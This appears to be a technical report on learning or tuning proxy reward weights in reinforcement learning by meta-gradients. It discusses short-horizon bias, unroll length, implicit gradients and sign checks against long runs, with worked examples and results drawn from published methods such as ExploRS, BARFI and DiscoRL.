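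If the robot arm has its hand at the cup, it might close the gripper half the time and knock the cup the other half. If closing leads to a true return of 0.3 and knocking to 0.1, the advantages are +0.1 and −0.1, and the tuner soon adds a reward for closing the gripper. The agent then no longer has to wait until the end of the episode to learn that closing was right. Much of the success of one-step tuners comes from turning information already in the true return into immediate reward.

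It also explains the limits of one-step tuners. If tossing the cup has succeeded once and careful placing never has, the tuner rewards tossing. Rare actions have especially little influence because the expectation weights each state-action pair by μ(s, a) and the formula multiplies by μ(s, a) again. An action taken a tenth as often, with the same advantage, has a hundredth of the influence.

Devidze proves the consequence for a corridor in which the agent starts n₁ steps from the only reward, with n₂ empty states on the other side. The table gives the number of time steps a simplified learner needs to find the best policy when n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40.

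| Reward used in training | Time steps needed |
|---|---|
| True reward only | At least 524,288 on average |
| With learned reward | At least 524,288 on average |
| With exploration bonus | 1,240 |
| With both | At most 62 |

The learned reward does not improve the bound on its own, because it cannot change before the first success. Once the bonus has brought the agent to the end of the corridor for the first time, the learned reward makes further successes unnecessary.

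The experiments added decoy rewards. In one task, the agent moves along a line and has to pick up the one correct key out of ten and carry it to a goal. In the harder version, the agent also gets 0.01 for reaching the goal area without the correct key. Averaged over 30 runs of this version, ExploRS did best, and three methods that learned a reward without an exploration bonus did worse than training on the true reward alone.

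Short-horizon bias would lead to this failure, but truncation may not be the only cause. One of the three methods fits its reward to a ranking of past episodes by true return and does not differentiate through policy updates. It failed too, presumably because most of the returns in those episodes came from the decoy. The result is also limited as evidence about LIRPG, because Devidze used a reimplementation that does not compute the original meta-gradients.

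ExploRS improves exploration partly by keeping the bonus out of the tuner's control. The bonus depends on visit counts and the constant c, so a tuner that accounts only for the reward immediately lost by exploring cannot reduce it.

### What the methods guarantee

In a 2026 survey, Bahrpeyma grades adaptive reward methods from G1, for a proof that the best policy stays the same, to G5, for no formal result and no check against the true objective. LIRPG and BiPaRS get G4 because they use measured true return to adjust the reward but have no theorem showing that the best policy stays the same. ExploRS gets G3 for its theorem, which covers only the corridor-like tasks described above. Of the six additive methods the survey classes as driven by measured performance, five get G4 and one gets G3.

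A G4 rating does not indicate when a method measures the true return. LIRPG uses the true return to check its reward after one update, while a designer who compares complete runs uses it after T updates. Only the second check can detect a proxy that helps early and harms later.

Bahrpeyma stresses that adjusting a proxy by measured return and preserving the best policy are not formally incompatible. If the proxy has the form studied by Ng and colleagues, its weight can change over time as long as the payment is

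γ·w_{k+1}·Φ(s') − w_k·Φ(s),

rather than w_k·(γΦ(s') − Φ(s)). For example, let γ = 1, with Φ = 0 when the hand is far from the cup and Φ = 1 when it is near. The hand moves to the cup and back, and the weight drops from 1 to 0.5 after the first move. The second formula pays 1 for approaching and −0.5 for leaving, so the arm gains 0.5 by ending where it began. The first pays 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel.

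As with fixed proxies of this form, the guarantee does not cover how fast the agent learns, so a short-horizon tuner could still leave the agent far from the best policy at the end of a limited run.

### Rewards for language models

Language-model training has a similar weighting problem. *SmartThinker* (2026) describes the usual way to train models to reason more briefly, which is to combine a reward for correct answers with a reward for short ones. Most such methods use GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, and keep the weight on length fixed, so they have no outer loop and no unroll. Brevity is also often a goal in itself, so a designer who wanted to tune the weight would first have to decide how much brevity counts in the true reward.

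One reason to avoid unrolling is the amount of computation it requires. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a reward for steps of reasoning by comparing a model's text with expert examples. It describes the full two-level problem as computationally demanding for language models and instead alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy under that reward. The reward update does not differentiate through the policy update, so K = 0 in this report's notation.

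*RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) keeps the two-level structure but learns feedback in words, not the weight on a numerical proxy.

Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, also learn a reward in an outer loop. They use implicit differentiation, which assumes that the inner loop has converged and so needs no unroll. They were motivated partly by language models but tested the method on tabular classification and on learning models of an environment. BARFI, a 2023 method discussed below, applies implicit differentiation to proxy rewards.

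They also solve a simple case exactly. Suppose a model predicts a number, the data contain noise with variance σ², and the reward is −u times the squared error. Training also includes an entropy bonus with weight λ. The best u is then λ/(2σ²), so u should halve if the noise variance doubles. This answer has no short-horizon bias, because it assumes a fully trained inner loop.

Another option is to search over rewards without differentiating. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a leading language model to write and repeatedly refine reward functions for GRPO training, then combines the best ones into a single reward. This kind of search has no unroll, but it does have a horizon if it scores candidates by training with them for a limited time. Bahrpeyma warns that choosing generated rewards from short training runs is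 sensitive to random variation between runs and can favour rewards that exploit the proxy measure. A reward that leads after a short run could also lose in a long one, as the learning-rate schedules of Mlodozeniec and colleagues did.

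## Do longer unrolls remove the bias?

Raising K reduces the bias in most experiments. But it also makes the meta-gradient noisier and takes more compute, so the best K can be as small as 3. Even a full unroll, with K = T, can leave some bias if the derivative omits the path through the data.

How much longer the unroll gets also matters. Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, called an outer objective myopic if it scores the agent after one update and non-myopic if it scores the agent after more than one. By that definition, a tuner with K = 2 is non-myopic even in a run of 5,000 updates.

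### What each extra update costs

Backpropagation has to store every intermediate policy, so its memory use grows in proportion to K. For each update, it also has to store the optimiser's running averages and the network's activations (the intermediate outputs of its layers).

*Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) greatly reduces the memory needed for each unrolled update, and also shortens its running time. Computing the meta-gradient requires Hessian-vector products. Standard software computes these by backpropagating through a backpropagation, which requires storing the intermediate results of both. But a Hessian-vector product is also the rate at which the gradient changes as θ moves along the vector, and a forward calculation can compute that rate exactly without storing the intermediate results of the inner backpropagation. In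 a representative test, the method cut the memory for intermediate results by up to 95% and running time by up to 25%.

The resources needed still grow in proportion to K, though. A tenfold reduction would allow K to rise from 5 to 50 at most, which is 1% of the robot arm's 5,000 updates.

Longer unrolls also allow fewer outer steps. If the tuner changes w once every K updates, a 5,000-update run includes 1,000 changes with K = 5 but only 50 with K = 100. With K = T, every change to w requires training a new policy from scratch.

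If there are only a few reward weights, the designer can avoid the memory problem by carrying dθ_i/dw forwards, as described in the section on truncation. But this gives the same derivative as calculating backwards, and that derivative can become useless over many updates.

### Explosions and cliffs

The meta-gradient contains products of the matrices A_i, which describe how each update stretches or shrinks a difference between two policies. If every update stretches a difference by 1%, 100 updates multiply it by about 2.7 and 5,000 updates by about 4 × 10²¹.

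Suppose the robot arm can toss the cup or place it, and it practises whichever it already does more. Let d be the lead of placing over tossing, starting at 0. Each update multiplies d by 1.1 and then adds 0.01(w − 0.5), where w is the weight on a proxy for careful handling. After the last update, the arm places the cup with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

| Updates | Placing, w = 0.49 | Placing, w = 0.51 | Slope at w = 0.50 | Slope at w = 0.51 |
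|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4996 | 0.5004 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 344 | 0.001 |

After 100 updates, the outcome is almost a step function of the reward weight w. At the jump, the slope is so steep that an outer step size of 0.01 would move w by more than 3. At w = 0.45, the slope is about 10⁻²⁷, so the tuner leaves w effectively unchanged, although a slightly higher weight would change the result completely. Both slopes are exact, so running more episodes would not fix either problem.

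Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found cliffs like this in real training (*Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, 2018). In one example, they trained a small network for 40 updates at each of 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, using the same randomness each time. The networks stayed similar at first but ended up very different from one another. When they tuned a neural network that computes the updates, the variance of the backpropagated gradient grew by about 25 orders of magnitude during outer training.

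The same paper shows why designers can't just keep K small. Metz and colleagues tuned the learning rate of Adam, a standard optimiser, on handwritten digits. They started close to the best value and divided runs of 10,000 updates into windows. With short windows, the tuner lowered the learning rate and made the result worse, whereas with windows of 1,000 or 10,000 updates it raised the rate and improved the result. The gradients from the first windows pushed strongly towards a higher rate, and those from later windows pushed weakly towards a lower one. Added up over the run, the gradients from short windows were anti-correlated with the true gradient.

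### Bandits and a room with changing rewards

In 2022, Vuorio and colleagues directly measured bias and variance. Their simplest task was a bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of 30 levers with noisy payoffs. The agent updated its policy every ten pulls. The tuner set two learning rates, one for the first eight updates and one for the remaining 21, to maximise average return over the agent's lifetime.

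They estimated the true meta-gradient with *finite differences*, training with slightly different settings and dividing the difference in return by the difference in settings. This doesn't require differentiating through the updates, so it automatically includes the path through the data.

In one experiment, the unroll covered the agent's whole lifetime. The usual estimator, which omits the sampling correction, moved the learning rates away from the local optimum. With the correction, the tuner reached the same optimum as it did with finite differences. So even without truncation, the remaining bias was large enough to lead the tuner to the wrong settings.

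They then shortened the unroll in a similar bandit where the agent's life lasted 79 updates. They chose windows of K updates at random points in that life, scored the return inside each window, and differentiated only through it. They compared the average estimate with the true meta-gradient at 25 points around the optimum.

Bias generally fell as K grew. Without the correction, bias varied so much across the 25 points that some longer windows may have had more bias than shorter ones. Comparing only the gradients' directions gave similar results, so the bias was not just in their magnitude.

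Variance rose quickly with both K and the weight on the correction. A full unroll with the full correction had no bias, but its variance was several orders of magnitude higher than that of a one-update unroll without the correction. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because the one-update gradient had about a tenth of the true gradient's magnitude, and scaling it up tenfold would raise its variance a hundredfold.

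The correction still helped in the bandit, where tuners that used more of it had generally reached better settings after 200,000 outer steps. But lengthening the window was usually the better option because it reduced bias while adding less variance.

The second task is closer to tuning a reward weight. An agent moves around a 5 × 5 room with two objects, one worth 1 and the other −1, and the two rewards swap every 6,400 steps. Meta-gradients tune a small network that takes recent average rewards as input and sets the weight on the entropy bonus. A good network could increase exploration after a swap and reduce it once the agent has found the object worth 1.

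Vuorio and colleagues tried windows of 8, 16, 32 and 64 updates. Each update used one 16-step episode from each of five copies of the room. If the steps between swaps are counted per copy, the swaps are about 400 updates apart, and even the longest window covers only about a sixth of that interval.

Window length largely determined which kind of local optimum the tuner reached. The sampling correction seemed to improve results with the shorter windows but made learning very slow with the longer ones. Each setting had only three random seeds, so small differences mean little. Vuorio and colleagues concluded that none of their estimators, including evolution strategies, was good enough to train complicated tuners on difficult problems.

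### Mixing several lengths

*One Step at a Time* (Bonnet, Caron and colleagues, 2021), which predates the paper on outer value functions, gives the clearest example of an intermediate K doing best. The experiments used the game Snake on a 12 × 12 board, where the maximum return is 143. During training, the tuner adjusted four settings, including the discount and the weight on the entropy bonus. The table gives the average final return over three runs and the standard deviation of the meta-gradient relative to its value at K = 1.

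| Unroll | Final return | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| None (settings fixed) | 67 | – |
| K = 1 | 85 | 1.0 |
| K = 3 | 114 | 4.6 |
| K = 5 | 97 | 8.6 |
| K = 10 | 86 | 23.5 |
| Mix of K = 1 to 3 | 115 | 1.7 |
| Mix of K = 1 to 5 | 113 | 2.6 |

The tuner did about as well with K = 10 as with K = 1. If the average gradient stayed the same length, bringing the noise at K = 10 down to the K = 1 level would take about 550 times as many samples. The exact ranking is uncertain because each setting had only three runs and returns at K = 1 varied by 28 points.

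A separate experiment suggests that noise caused the decline. On a simple prediction task, Bonnet and colleagues averaged 256 meta-gradients before every outer step, which removed most of the noise. Longer unrolls then led to faster learning and better results. The agent takes no actions in this task, so the tuned settings cannot change its data and no sampling correction is needed. In Snake the agent does act, so some of the decline there could come from bias in the uncorrected derivative. *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, from the same year, also found no clear gain from a longer horizon with ordinary meta-gradients.

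The last two rows of the table use a weighted average of the meta-gradients for every length up to K. The gradient for length i has a weight proportional to κ^(i−1), with κ = 1 − 1/K, so for K = 3 the weights are 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. This average was much less noisy than the plain K = 3 gradient, and the final returns varied less between runs.

The mix reduces noise partly by giving short unrolls the most weight, so it also has more short-horizon bias than a plain unroll of the same length. In the tossing example from the section on wrong weights, the slope at w = 0.5 turns positive once K exceeds 25 with a plain unroll, but K has to reach 41 with the mix.

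Looking ahead also uses a lot of data. Bonnet and colleagues trained the agent K updates ahead, computed the meta-gradient, and then kept only the first update. With K = 10, the agent needs roughly ten times as many episodes, which for the robot arm is about 500,000 instead of 50,000. The researchers suggest looking back over past updates instead, which would let a tuner reuse its data.

### A full horizon with too few outer steps

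*Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato, 2021) tests the full horizon outside reinforcement learning. The table gives the median test errors (lower is better) for the mixed results mentioned earlier. Both methods use exact derivatives.

| Dataset | Short horizon | Full horizon |
|---|---|---|
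| UCI Energy | 10 | 7.3 |
| Kin8nm (× 1,000) | 53 | 31 |
| UCI Power | 33 | 22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.434 | 0.436 |

The full-horizon tuner restarted these short runs after every outer step, so it used 30 to 50 times as much computation as the short-horizon one. The table therefore shows the benefit of a longer horizon when computation is plentiful.

Clarke and colleagues then tried the full horizon on UCI Energy with runs of the normal length, 4,000 updates. This time it did much worse than the short horizon:

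| Method | Complete runs | Outer steps | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random settings | 1 | 0 | 8.3 |
| Short horizon | 1 | 400 | 0.34 |
| Full horizon | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 30 | – | 0.23 |

They attribute the poor result mainly to the number of outer steps. Thirty steps were too few to get from a random starting point to good settings, even though each step used the full horizon. The short-horizon tuner took 400 biased steps and came much closer.

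Bayesian optimisation gave the lowest error, with about the same amount of computation as the full-horizon tuner. It fits a model to the results of complete runs and uses the model to choose the next settings to try. It doesn't differentiate through training, so exploding derivatives can't affect it, and it can jump to distant settings. This comparison involved only three settings, and this kind of search becomes much harder with many more. But a designer with two or three constant reward weights would probably do better to use 30 complete runs for a search than for 30 full-horizon gradient steps.

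A moderate increase in K didn't help on Fashion-MNIST either. In runs of 10,000 updates, Clarke and colleagues raised K to 200 updates and cut the number of outer steps to 50 to keep the amount of computation the same. The median error rose from 0.385 to 0.399. They again suspect that the tuner had too few outer steps to finish adjusting the settings.

### Discovering a learning rule at scale

The largest recent system of this kind is Google DeepMind's DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*). Its outer loop tunes a neural network that is the whole learning rule. The network takes an agent's predictions and rewards and produces the targets for the agent's next update, so its parameters correspond to w. Hundreds of agents train in parallel with the same rule, each in its own environment, and the outer loop uses their performance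 to compute a meta-gradient. The resulting rule matched or beat leading hand-designed methods on several benchmarks, including games the outer loop had not used.

DiscoRL's agents had very long lifetimes of 20 to 200 million steps, according to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), a small-scale study that followed DiscoRL's procedure. Gaspard's own agents lived for 100,000 to 1 million steps and collected 280 new steps per update, so T was between about 360 and 3,600. At the same rate, a DiscoRL agent would make about 70,000 to 700,000 updates.

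To reduce the resources needed for meta-gradients, Oh and colleagues use the mixed-mode method of Kemaev and colleagues, recompute intermediate results instead of storing them, calculate at lower numerical precision, and move parameters out of the accelerators' memory when they aren't needed. Even with these techniques, the resources needed for an unrolled update still grow with K, and the larger version of the rule took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores.

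A population of agents can partly make up for a short unroll. In Gaspard's version, each agent has a randomly chosen lifetime and a new agent replaces it at the end, so the population soon contains agents of different ages. The outer loop can then average over early, middle and late training at every step, as with the random windows in the bandit. But a window shorter than 1,000 updates can't link an early change to the rule with a benefit that appears 1,000 updates later, however many agents there are. In Metz and colleagues' learning-rate experiment, short windows also covered whole runs, and the combined gradient still tended to point the wrong way.

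Gaspard's results also show that a short evaluation can easily miss progress. On Acrobot, where an agent must swing a two-part arm up to a target height, new agents trained with the discovered rule scored −499 after 500,000 steps, no better than with an untrained rule. After 4 million steps, they averaged −227, and four of the five had learned to reach the goal.

### Comparing the sign with long runs

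A designer can check whether a given K is long enough without knowing the exact meta-gradient. The tuner can often cope with a gradient of the wrong length, but one with the wrong sign moves the weight in the wrong direction. The check compares that sign with finite differences over long runs, which Vuorio and colleagues used as their reference in the bandit:

1. Save the policy at a few stages of an ordinary run, because the sign can change during training.
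2. From each saved policy, estimate the meta-gradient for several unroll lengths, such as K = 1, 5, 25 and 100. Repeat each estimate until the average is at least two standard errors from 0, or record that the sign is unclear.
3. From the same policy, train to the end of the run once with w + δ and once with w − δ, and compare the true returns. Repeat with several pairs of runs.
4. If the signs disagree, repeat the comparison with runs of only K updates.

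The last step helps to find the cause. Suppose the long runs show that w should go up:

| Meta-gradient at K | Short runs of K updates | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | K is long enough at this point |
| Down | Down | The objective is too short |
| Down | Up | The derivative is wrong, perhaps because it omits the path through the data |
| Unclear | Up | The meta-gradient is too noisy |

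A sampling correction won't fix the sign of the meta-gradient if the objective's horizon is too short. A longer unroll extends the horizon, but it may increase the error if the derivative is wrong.

In the tossing example at w = 0.5, the slope is negative for K = 5 and positive for K = 100. With δ = 0.1, complete runs of 100 updates succeed in 46% of attempts at the higher weight and 31% at the lower one. These runs require more training, but about 100 test episodes per policy are enough to detect the difference. After five updates, the success rates are 0.59% at the higher weight and 0.79% at the lower one, and detecting the difference takes nearly 14,000 episodes per policy.

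Starting both runs of a pair with the same random seed reduces noise only while the runs stay similar. In the experiment by Metz and colleagues, the runs had separated within 40 updates, so pairs of long runs behave almost like independent runs, and the designer needs several pairs. For the robot arm, five pairs of complete runs would take 500,000 episodes, which is practical in a simulator but not on a physical robot.

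If w is a neural network with thousands of parameters, testing each one separately is impractical. The designer can instead do two runs, shifting all the parameters a short distance along the K-step meta-gradient in the first and the same distance against it in the second. If the first run ends with the lower true return, the K-step gradient points the wrong way overall. Testing a single weight also takes two runs.

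The size of δ matters too. In the cliff example, the derivative at w = 0.45 is practically 0, but a run at 0.35 ends with almost no placing and a run at 0.55 ends with almost nothing but placing. A very small δ would miss the cliff, as the derivative does. It would also miss the better weights beyond the dip in the tossing example, which a few complete runs at widely spaced weights would reveal.

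When successes are very rare, even long runs may not determine the sign, and the designer should probably make successes more frequent first.

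## Can the later updates be summarised instead of unrolled?

A tuner can take 5,000 updates into account without differentiating through them. It can learn to predict how much true reward the rest of the run will bring, or it can assume that the inner loop runs until the policy settles and calculate how a different weight would change the settled policy. Prediction has worked in small worlds where the tuner had already been trained on many complete lifetimes. The second method works within a single run and needs little memory, but it ignores how fast the policy learns, and faster learning is usually the reason for having a proxy.

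### Predicting the rest of the lifetime

Zheng and colleagues took the first route in 2020. Their tuner cuts the derivative after K = 5 policy updates, but it scores each action by the true reward that follows in the whole lifetime, including later episodes. The recorded window ends long before the lifetime does, so a *lifetime value function* V estimates the remainder. For an action at step t, with n recorded steps left in the window, the score is

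G_t = r_{t+1} + γ·r_{t+2} + … + γ^{n−1}·r_{t+n} + γ^n·V(h_{t+n}).

Here r is the true reward and h_{t+n} is the agent's history of observations, actions and rewards since its lifetime began. An ordinary critic predicts reward up to the end of the episode, but V predicts past that point, so its estimate can include the benefit of what the agent will learn later.

This fixes the shortened objective but not the shortened derivative. Suppose a larger w at update 10 makes the robot arm more likely to grip, and the change in θ lasts until update 60. The tuner counts the extra grips at updates 11 to 15 and, through V, whatever the arm later gains from trying them. It omits the extra grips at update 60 that come directly from the lasting change in θ.

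### A losing episode that pays later

Zheng and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds. The agent trained only on a learned reward, so w stands for the parameters of the network that produces that reward. The network takes the agent's history as input, which lets it reward an action in one episode and discourage the same action in the next.

| World | Episodes per lifetime | Steps per update | Most updates per lifetime |
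|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | 200 | 8 | 2,500 |
| Random ABC | 50 | 4 | 125 |
| Key-Box | 5,000 | 16 | 31,250 |
| Non-stationary ABC | 1,000 | 4 | 2,500 |

In Empty Rooms, the agent has to find an invisible goal that stays in one place for the whole lifetime. The learned reward led new agents to unvisited squares until they found the goal, and then stopped encouraging exploration. Averaged over 30 random seeds, these agents learned faster than agents with a standard bonus for rarely visited states. The standard bonus kept pulling agents away from the goal after they had found it.

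The other three worlds contain objects whose values the agent doesn't know. In Random ABC, object A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, with new values for each lifetime. Key-Box hides the same rewards in boxes that open only after the agent picks up a key. Agents trained on the true reward alone never learned to open a box, while those with the learned reward came close to the best possible exploration.

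In Non-stationary ABC, the values of A and C swap every 250 episodes. The learned reward turned negative a few episodes before each swap. This made the agent's behaviour more random, so it adapted quickly when the values changed.

Zheng and colleagues then replaced the lifetime return with the return of the current episode. The lifetime version did better in all three worlds with objects, and Random ABC shows why. A is worth 0 on average and C is worth 0.25, so going straight to C gives the best expected return for a single episode. The better of the two, however, is worth about 0.40 on average. An agent that tries A first and C second gives up 0.25 in the first episode, gains about 0.15 in every episode from the third onwards, and is ahead after four episodes.

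The lifetime return did not have this advantage in Empty Rooms. A likely reason is that searching is not penalised there, since an episode that misses the goal returns 0 wherever the agent went.

The word "lifetime" overstates the tuner's horizon. All four experiments used an outer discount of 0.99 per time step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value and one 460 steps away for 1%. Because the score runs across updates, this discount also limits how many later updates affect it much. In Key-Box, 100 steps is about six policy updates, and 460 is about 29 out of a possible 31,250. The experiments therefore show that a value function can carry credit from one episode to later ones, but not that it can predict the result of thousands of updates.

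### What if there is only one run?

The learned reward came from much earlier experience that the comparison agents did not have. The outer loop changed w 200,000 times, each time using five policy updates in each of 64 parallel lifetimes, for a total of 64 million policy updates. That amounts to at least 500,000 complete lifetimes in Random ABC and about 2,000 in Key-Box. For the robot arm, even 2,000 lifetimes would take 100 million episodes.

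With a single run, V has no completed lifetime to train on. At update 100 of 5,000, it has to predict the value of skills that the arm hasn't learned yet, without data on the rewards they will bring. If V extrapolates the present return, it only multiplies the short-horizon score by a constant, and the tuner still selects the same weight. Before the first success, V predicts 0, as an ordinary critic does.

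A designer could instead learn the reward in a simulator or on related tasks and then use it in the real run. Zheng and colleagues found some encouraging evidence for this. A reward learned with one kind of agent also helped agents whose controls were reversed and agents that used a different learning method, Q-learning. But the new agents were in the same worlds, with the same kinds of objects, that the tuner had learned from.

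### Differentiating the end point

The second method needs no earlier lifetimes. Suppose the inner loop runs until its updates no longer change the policy, and call the final parameters θ\*. The weighted gradient must be zero there:

g_true(θ\*) + w·g_proxy(θ\*) = 0.

If w rises slightly, θ\* has to move so that the sum stays at zero. Differentiating with respect to w gives

H·dθ\*/dw + g_proxy(θ\*) = 0,

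where H is again the Hessian of the weighted objective. Solving for dθ\*/dw and applying the chain rule gives the *implicit gradient*:

dJ/dw = −∇J(θ\*)·H⁻¹·g_proxy(θ\*).

The formula contains no earlier policy, so the tuner doesn't have to store the path to θ\* and its memory use does not grow with T.

The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ converts the strength of the proxy's push into a distance. The proxy pushes the policy away from its old maximum until the opposing slope of the objective balances the push. A push of 1 moves the maximum by 1 in a direction where the curvature is 1, and by 100 in a direction where it is 0.01.

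A policy with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so inverting it directly is out of the question. The usual substitute is the *Neumann series*, the matrix version of 1/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² + …:

−H⁻¹ = η·(I + (I + ηH) + (I + ηH)² + …),

where η is a number small enough for the terms to shrink. Each further term takes one Hessian-vector product, which software can compute without ever forming H.

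In practice the tuner also has to truncate this series. If every update took place at θ\*, each matrix A_i would equal I + αH, and the unrolled derivative dθ_K/dw would be exactly the first K terms of the series with η = α. Stopping after K terms therefore limits the derivative to K updates. The error shrinks at the same geometric rate as in the bound of Shaban and colleagues, so nearly flat directions can again need thousands of terms. The objective still measures the result of long training, provided that the policy has converged.

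### A fully trained agent needs no proxy

Convergence has an awkward consequence for a proxy's weight. The two gradients cancel at θ\*, so ∇J(θ\*) = −w·g_proxy(θ\*). Substituting this into the implicit gradient gives

dJ/dw = w·(g_proxy·H⁻¹·g_proxy).

If θ\* is a maximum with negative curvature in every direction, the bracket is negative whenever the proxy's gradient is nonzero. The meta-gradient then always pushes the weight toward zero, whatever the task or proxy. This agrees with the first section, since an inner loop that finds the maximum does best with w = 0.

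The reaching-speed example shows the drawback. In that example, θ\* = 10 + w, so the implicit gradient is −w. The table compares the weights that three tuners would choose if each kept its weight constant throughout the run.

| Tuner's objective | w | True return after 3 updates | True return at convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return after 1 update | 10 | −28.1 | −50 |
| Return after 3 updates | 1.43 | 0 | −1.02 |
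| Return at convergence | 0 | −0.78 | 0 |

If the run lasts three updates, the implicit tuner removes a proxy that would have brought the arm to exactly the right speed by the end. This is the reverse of short-horizon bias, because the tuner optimises for a run much longer than the real one. In Sorg's experiment with worms and fish, the implicit tuner would have favoured fishing even in lifetimes too short for the agent to benefit from learning to fish.

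The proxies of Ng and colleagues are an extreme case because they leave the best policy unchanged. If the inner loop always finds that policy, the implicit gradient is 0 at every weight. The arm might learn the policy in 500 updates with one weight and 50,000 with another, but the gradient would not move the tuner towards the faster weight.

### BARFI

*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) applies implicit gradients to proxy rewards. Its method, BARFI, learns a weight for the true reward, a weight for the proxy and an additional reward, all three of which can depend on the state.

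They recognised that ignoring the proxy can always be a solution. To steer the tuner towards rewards that speed up learning, they also let it adjust the inner loop's discount and penalised high values. An agent with a low discount pursues only rewards that come soon, so it can do well on the true task only if its training reward gives prompt, useful feedback. The penalty is a stand-in for learning speed and doesn't measure the return after T updates.

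The first tests used two standard tasks, CartPole and MountainCar. The best possible score in CartPole is 500. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and the true reward is 1 at the top and 0 everywhere else.

| Task and proxy | True reward plus proxy | BARFI |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, rewards a good controller's actions | 498.9 | 487.2 |
| CartPole, rewards the opposite actions | 9.0 | 475.5 |
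| MountainCar, rewards building up momentum | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MountainCar, rewards speed | 0.63 | 0.90 |

BARFI lost little performance when the proxy reward was good and kept the agent from failing when it was bad. In a separate grid world, the proxy gave a bonus of 50 for entering the central square. An agent that simply added the proxy to the task reward circled there instead of going to the goal, whereas BARFI learned to turn the bonus into a penalty.

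The experiment closest to tuning a single reward weight used the HalfCheetah robot. The true reward was forward movement, the proxy was a penalty for using the joints' motors, and the discount was fixed. With the usual penalty, every method learned. When Gupta and colleagues made the penalty four times as large, only the two versions of BARFI learned. An implicit gradient should be best at removing a harmful proxy, because at convergence it moves every weight towards 0.

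The second version of BARFI differentiated through every policy update between changes to the weights. It also learned with the larger cost, but its memory use and computing time grew with the number of updates, which the implicit version avoided. Gupta and colleagues, citing Wu and colleagues, argue that one or a few updates cannot fully represent the result of the inner loop. But they did not test a one-step tuner, and their experiments don't measure how much short-horizon bias BARFI removes.

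BARFI may also look less far ahead than its formula suggests. It makes only 15 policy updates between changes to the weights, starting from the previous policy. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may not converge in that time, but argue that the error is limited if it is close to convergence. Early in a run it may not be close, and ∇J then describes what would help the current policy. In the tossing example, that gradient at first favours tossing.

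The series is also short. In CartPole, BARFI used six terms with η = 0.0005. These settings recover 98% of the inverse in a direction with curvature 1,000, but only 0.3% in a direction with curvature 1. A penalty on large policy parameters gave otherwise flat directions a curvature of 1. In those directions the six terms are almost identical, so the formula reduces to a small multiple of ∇J·g_proxy, the dot product that a one-step tuner uses.

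### What do the convergence theorems assume?

Implicit gradients also appear in work on learning rewards from human preferences. In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) train a policy on a learned reward in the inner loop. In the outer loop, they adjust the reward to predict which of two episodes a person would prefer. The episodes come from the policy, so changing the reward also changes the data used to evaluate it in the outer loop. They point out that earlier methods left out this effect.

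They prove that after R outer steps, the average squared length of the outer gradient is at most of order 1/R. The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The inner problem has a single best policy.
- The inner gradient is large wherever the policy is far from the best one (the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*).
- The Hessian has no eigenvalue near zero, so it has an inverse.
- The algorithm has exact gradients and Hessians.

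Because of the last assumption, the theorem covers only the number of outer steps, not the number of episodes each one takes. The second assumption excludes plateaus, but an arm that has never succeeded is on a plateau unless the proxy provides a slope. The third fails for an ordinary softmax policy because adding the same amount to every action's score doesn't change the policy, so the curvature in that direction is zero.

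The Hessian formula in *PARL* also leaves out the path through the data. In the gripping example from the section on truncation, this omission gives the second derivative the wrong sign at a success rate of 0.1. At 0.99, near convergence, it changes the result by only about 1%.

Despite these gaps, the method worked well on three simulated robot tasks, each run with five random seeds and preferences generated by a program. Chakraborty and colleagues report that it needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods.

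Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, avoid the Hessian. They note that the second assumption has been proved for reinforcement learning only in a weaker form that is not uniform across policies. They therefore add an entropy bonus with weight λ to the inner objective. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/λ), where Q is the action's long-run value including the entropy bonus.

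A one-decision example shows what this achieves. Placing the cup earns a true reward of 1 and tossing it earns 0.3, while a proxy pays 1 for tossing. Without the entropy bonus, a fully trained arm always places the cup if w is below 0.7 and always tosses it if w is above. The slope is 0 on both sides of the jump, so the tuner has nothing to follow. With the bonus, the slope is

dJ/dw = (covariance of true reward and proxy)/λ.

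At w = 1 and λ = 0.1, the arm places the cup 4.7% of the time and the slope is −0.32, so the tuner lowers w. At λ = 0.01, the slope is about −10⁻¹¹, which is too small to use. The bonus also changes the earlier conclusion about w = 0, where a proxy that correlates with true reward now has a positive slope because raising its weight counteracts the randomness the bonus adds.

For longer episodes, the discounted sum of future proxy rewards replaces the immediate proxy reward. The agent can learn this sum like any other value function. Computing it exactly still involves inverting a matrix, but the inverse exists whenever γ is below 1. Yang and colleagues name reward shaping for sparse rewards as an application. Their theory covers only problems with finitely many states and actions.

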